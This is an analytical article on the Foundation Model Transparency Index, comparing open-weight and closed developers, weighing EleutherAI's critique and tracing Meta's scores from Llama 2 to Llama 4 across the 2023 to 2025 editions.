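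## Does releasing a model's weights make its developer transparent?

Releasing a model's weights gives people access to the model but only some of the information about it and its developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses "openness" for public access to at least a model's weights and "transparency" for public access to information. Someone who downloads Llama 2 can count its parameters, time its answers, test it for harmful output and retrain it. They must rely on Meta and its partners to learn which websites the training text came from, what the annotators earned and how many people use the model, because the weights don't contain those facts.

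Access also lets outsiders check some of a developer's claims, a benefit that a disclosure score doesn't measure. EleutherAI argues that without a model's weights and training data, outsiders must take many of these claims on trust. Anyone can check Meta's figure of 70 billion parameters by examining the model files, but the files don't show how many GPU-hours the training took.

### Open-weight and closed developers in 2023

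In the 2023 index, the three open-weight developers averaged 51 points. The seven closed developers, which did not let the public download their weights, averaged 31. Bommasani and colleagues compared the two groups in each domain:

| Domain | Open-weight mean | Closed mean | Open-weight median | Closed median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 53% | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| Model | 51% | 39% | 48% | 45% |
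| Downstream | 49% | 43% | 51% | 43% |

About two-thirds of the 20-point gap between open and closed developers comes from the upstream domain. Open developers also scored higher downstream, which is more surprising because closed developers can usually see more of how people use their models. Closed developers averaged higher in seven of the 23 subdomains, including Risks, Model Mitigations and Usage Policy. The researchers suggest that some had more resources or stronger incentives to address these subjects, and closer contact with their products' users.

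Meta could have earned all 14 of Llama 2's upstream points without releasing the weights. It earned them mainly by publishing a detailed research paper, which a closed developer could also do. The 2023 gap between open and closed developers therefore probably arose because the companies that released weights also tended to document their work as researchers do.

Bommasani and colleagues do not consider these results enough evidence to claim that all open developers are more transparent, because the open and closed developers they assessed were among the best-resourced. Three companies are also too few to show what is typical of open-weight developers, and Meta was unusual even among the three. Its scores matched Hugging Face's on 89% of downstream indicators but only 53% of upstream ones.

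### How many points came from the weights?

Two of Llama 2's points follow directly from its downloadable weights. One is for full access to the model. The other is for the number of applications that depend on it, which the scorers took from Hugging Face's public list. Removing both narrows Llama 2's lead over GPT-4 from six points to four.

A broader test also removes the points for size, components, architecture and inference duration, because people who have the model can generally work these out.

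| Points removed | Llama 2 | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 53 | 48 |
| Full access and applications | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| Also size, components, architecture and inference duration | 48 | 47 | 48 |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 tie on the broader test. That test probably removes too many points, because a closed developer can also publish the facts they cover, and Google and Anthropic both earned the architecture point. Llama 2 has nine points that no closed developer earned, but several of them, such as those for energy, carbon emissions and the use of human labor, cover facts that cannot be learned from the weights.

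Llama 2 earned between two and six of its 54 points because Meta released its weights. Without them, it might not have finished ahead of GPT-4, but most of its score came from what Meta wrote.

### The EleutherAI critique

Eight days after the index came out, Lambert (2023) published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a critique written with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. EleutherAI posted it too, and the authors later revised it.

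They mainly object that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They distinguish a model, which a team can release once with a paper and a license, from a hosted service, which a company keeps running and policing. They identify more than ten questions that they think don't apply to BLOOMZ or any research model under a permissive license. This objection is weaker for Llama 2, which Meta offered to businesses and distributed through Microsoft.

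The critics also argue that the index undervalues the release of weights and data, which they consider the two most fundamental questions of transparency. These account for three of the 100 points, one for full access to the model and two for access to the data. The critics estimate that a project that focused on releasing its data, model and evaluation procedures could score as low as 30. GPT-4 received half the points for Methods and for Model Basics, but in their view OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model, and they would have given it zero as a piece of research.

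In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators. These cover full access, black-box access (sending the model inputs and seeing its outputs), the procedure for requesting access, and three kinds of information about model updates. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned all of these points except the one for full access, which they admitted they had overlooked in their first version.

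The critics have the better argument here, since five of the six points don't distinguish Llama 2 from GPT-4. Whether one point for weights is too few depends on what the index is for. A researcher who wants to reproduce or test a model would reasonably give weights and data far more. A low value makes sense for someone who wants to know about wages, copyright or social impact, because the weights are little help with those questions.

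The critics also object to the points for risks and mitigations, which put Llama 2 ahead of BLOOMZ. They compare a developer that writes about possible harms to a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The pamphlets may be a good idea, they say, but they don't make the company more transparent. The comparison is fair for general warnings but works less well for Meta's test results, which gave specific information about Llama 2, such as how often it produced toxic text.

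The critics also predicted that companies would treat the index as a checklist and hire staff to write documents of little value, which would favor large, established firms. Bommasani and colleagues had listed gaming of the index as a risk. Later scores give little support to the idea that larger companies rank higher. In 2025, Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while the much larger Google and Meta scored 41 and 31.

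The critics also allege factual errors. For example, BLOOMZ got no point for disclosing who owned its hardware, but they say this information is in the BLOOMZ paper, which the model's documentation links to. Lambert and the co-authors first rescored BLOOMZ at 87% and later revised this to 85%. They acknowledge that all of them either worked on the BLOOMZ project or belong to institutions that did. They did not rescore Llama 2 by the same standards, so their 85% is not comparable with Meta's 54%. Still, the hardware point alone would have tied the two models, and one more correction in BLOOMZ's favor would have put it first.

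Much of the disagreement over BLOOMZ comes from the rule that a developer earns points only for what it states explicitly. On the user-data questions, the index's creators told the critics that a developer could earn points by saying that it does not store or sell such data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) defends the rule, arguing that it removes guesswork and lets anyone repeat the scoring. The paper also reports that several companies asked for some indicators to be marked "not applicable," which the yes-or-no scoring did not allow.

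The 2025 edition changed several things the critics had complained about, though the critique may not have been the reason. A developer that rents its computing power can now earn the energy point by saying that it lacks the figure and naming the provider that has it. The researchers dropped the questions about justifying enforcement decisions and hearing appeals. They also made the reproducibility requirement stricter, so a developer has to publish the code and prompts behind an evaluation. Open weights still earn one point of 100, and the indicators for outside access to the data, a replicable description of the data, and training code add three more.

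### Is Llama 2 open source?

Meta has promoted Llama 2 as open source, a term with a stricter meaning than "open-weight." The best-known definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that sets standards for software licenses. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) lists its ten conditions, including that a license may not discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavor. Meta's license limits who may use Llama 2 and what they may use it for, so it does not meet these conditions.

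The missing training data is another obstacle to transparency. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Meta's practice is therefore common among developers that release weights, but Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code.

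In its NTIA filing, Meta argues coherently for releasing weights without datasets, but that argument does not make the released models open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### Meta's scores in 2024 and 2025

The second edition of the index appeared in May 2024. It kept the same 100 indicators, but the researchers asked each company to submit a report, which could include information that had not been public before. Meta chose the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as its flagship and scored 60. For the third edition, in December 2025, Meta again submitted its own report, this time on Llama 4, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Meta scored 31. The paper gives 28 in one passage, but 31 fits its other figures.

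| Domain | 2023: Llama 2 | 2024: Llama 2 70B | 2025: Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 14 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 7 of 34 |
| Model | 22 of 33 | 25 of 33 | 12 of 30 |
| Downstream | 18 of 35 | 20 of 35 | 12 of 36 |
| Total | 54 | 60 | 31 |

In 2024 Meta gained two points for capabilities, one for risks, one for compute and two for downstream indicators. The compute point was probably for hardware, because Meta now reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors. That may be the size of a whole cluster rather than the number of processors that trained Llama 2. Running continuously, 16,000 processors would have completed Llama 2's 3.3 million GPU-hours of training in about nine days, but Meta's model card gives a training period of January to July.

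At least part of the increase may not reflect new disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* quotes the list of risk categories in the Llama 2 paper as an example of what Meta disclosed about permitted and prohibited model behavior in 2024. But Meta had published that paper in July 2023, and the scorers gave Meta no point for this indicator in the first edition.

Meta's six-point gain was also small by comparison. The eight developers scored in both years gained 19 points on average, and three closed developers, Aleph Alpha, AI21 Labs and IBM, finished ahead of Meta. The median open-weight developer still scored 5.5 points more than the median closed one, according to Bommasani and colleagues, but the two medians were equal downstream. Adept, which had released the weights of its model Fuyu-8B, came last with 33 points and earned only one of the 32 upstream points. (The claim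 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a closed developer came last in every edition is therefore wrong for 2024.)

By 2025, Meta had fallen from first to last among the six companies scored in all three editions of the index. The table below also includes IBM and Mistral, which joined in 2024 and later changed how they released their flagship models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Editions with an open-weight flagship |
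|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | None |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | None |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | None |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | None |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | All three |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 2025 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 2024 |

Some of Meta's decline came from disclosing less information. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and it no longer disclosed the model's training stages and objectives or its instructions for people creating data. It reported using Nvidia H100 processors for 7.38 million GPU-hours but did not say how many processors it used. It earned none of the five points for model mitigations. Meta still disclosed the size of its training data and its emissions, an estimated 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent before counting its purchases of renewable energy. Among the other large US technology companies,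 only IBM disclosed anything about the environmental impact of training.

The new indicators account for another part of the decline, though it is hard to tell how much. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 from scratch and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some mergers especially hurt Meta's score. Llama 2 had earned six separate points for basic facts such as its size and architecture, but in 2025 a single indicator covered most of them.

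The other five companies in the long-running group faced the same new questions and lost seven points on average, compared with Meta's 29. This suggests that the revision alone does not explain Meta's fall, although it may have hurt Meta more than the others. A lack of participation does not explain Meta's low score either. Anthropic did not write its own report, so the researchers compiled one from public information, and Anthropic still scored 15 points more than Meta.

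Open-weight developers still led in 2025, averaging 50 points against 35 for closed developers, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which the researchers consider arguably the most prominent open-weight developers, averaged 30. Writer scored 72 without releasing the weights of its flagship model.

Changes in release policy between 2024 and 2025 had no consistent effect on companies' transparency scores. IBM released its flagship model's weights and gained 31 points, but AI21 Labs did the same and lost nine. Mistral switched to a closed flagship and lost 37, while Meta kept releasing weights and lost 29.

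A company's customers may affect its transparency more than its release policy does. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of any other group. The researchers suggest that businesses building on a model take on some of its risks, and so want to know about its data and safety testing. They classed Meta as a consumer company, which would give it less reason to provide this information. These groups are small, and IBM and AI21 Labs are also open-weight developers, so the effects of customers and release policy cannot be cleanly separated in these scores.

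The project's website presents the December 2025 edition as current, so the index has not scored Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026.
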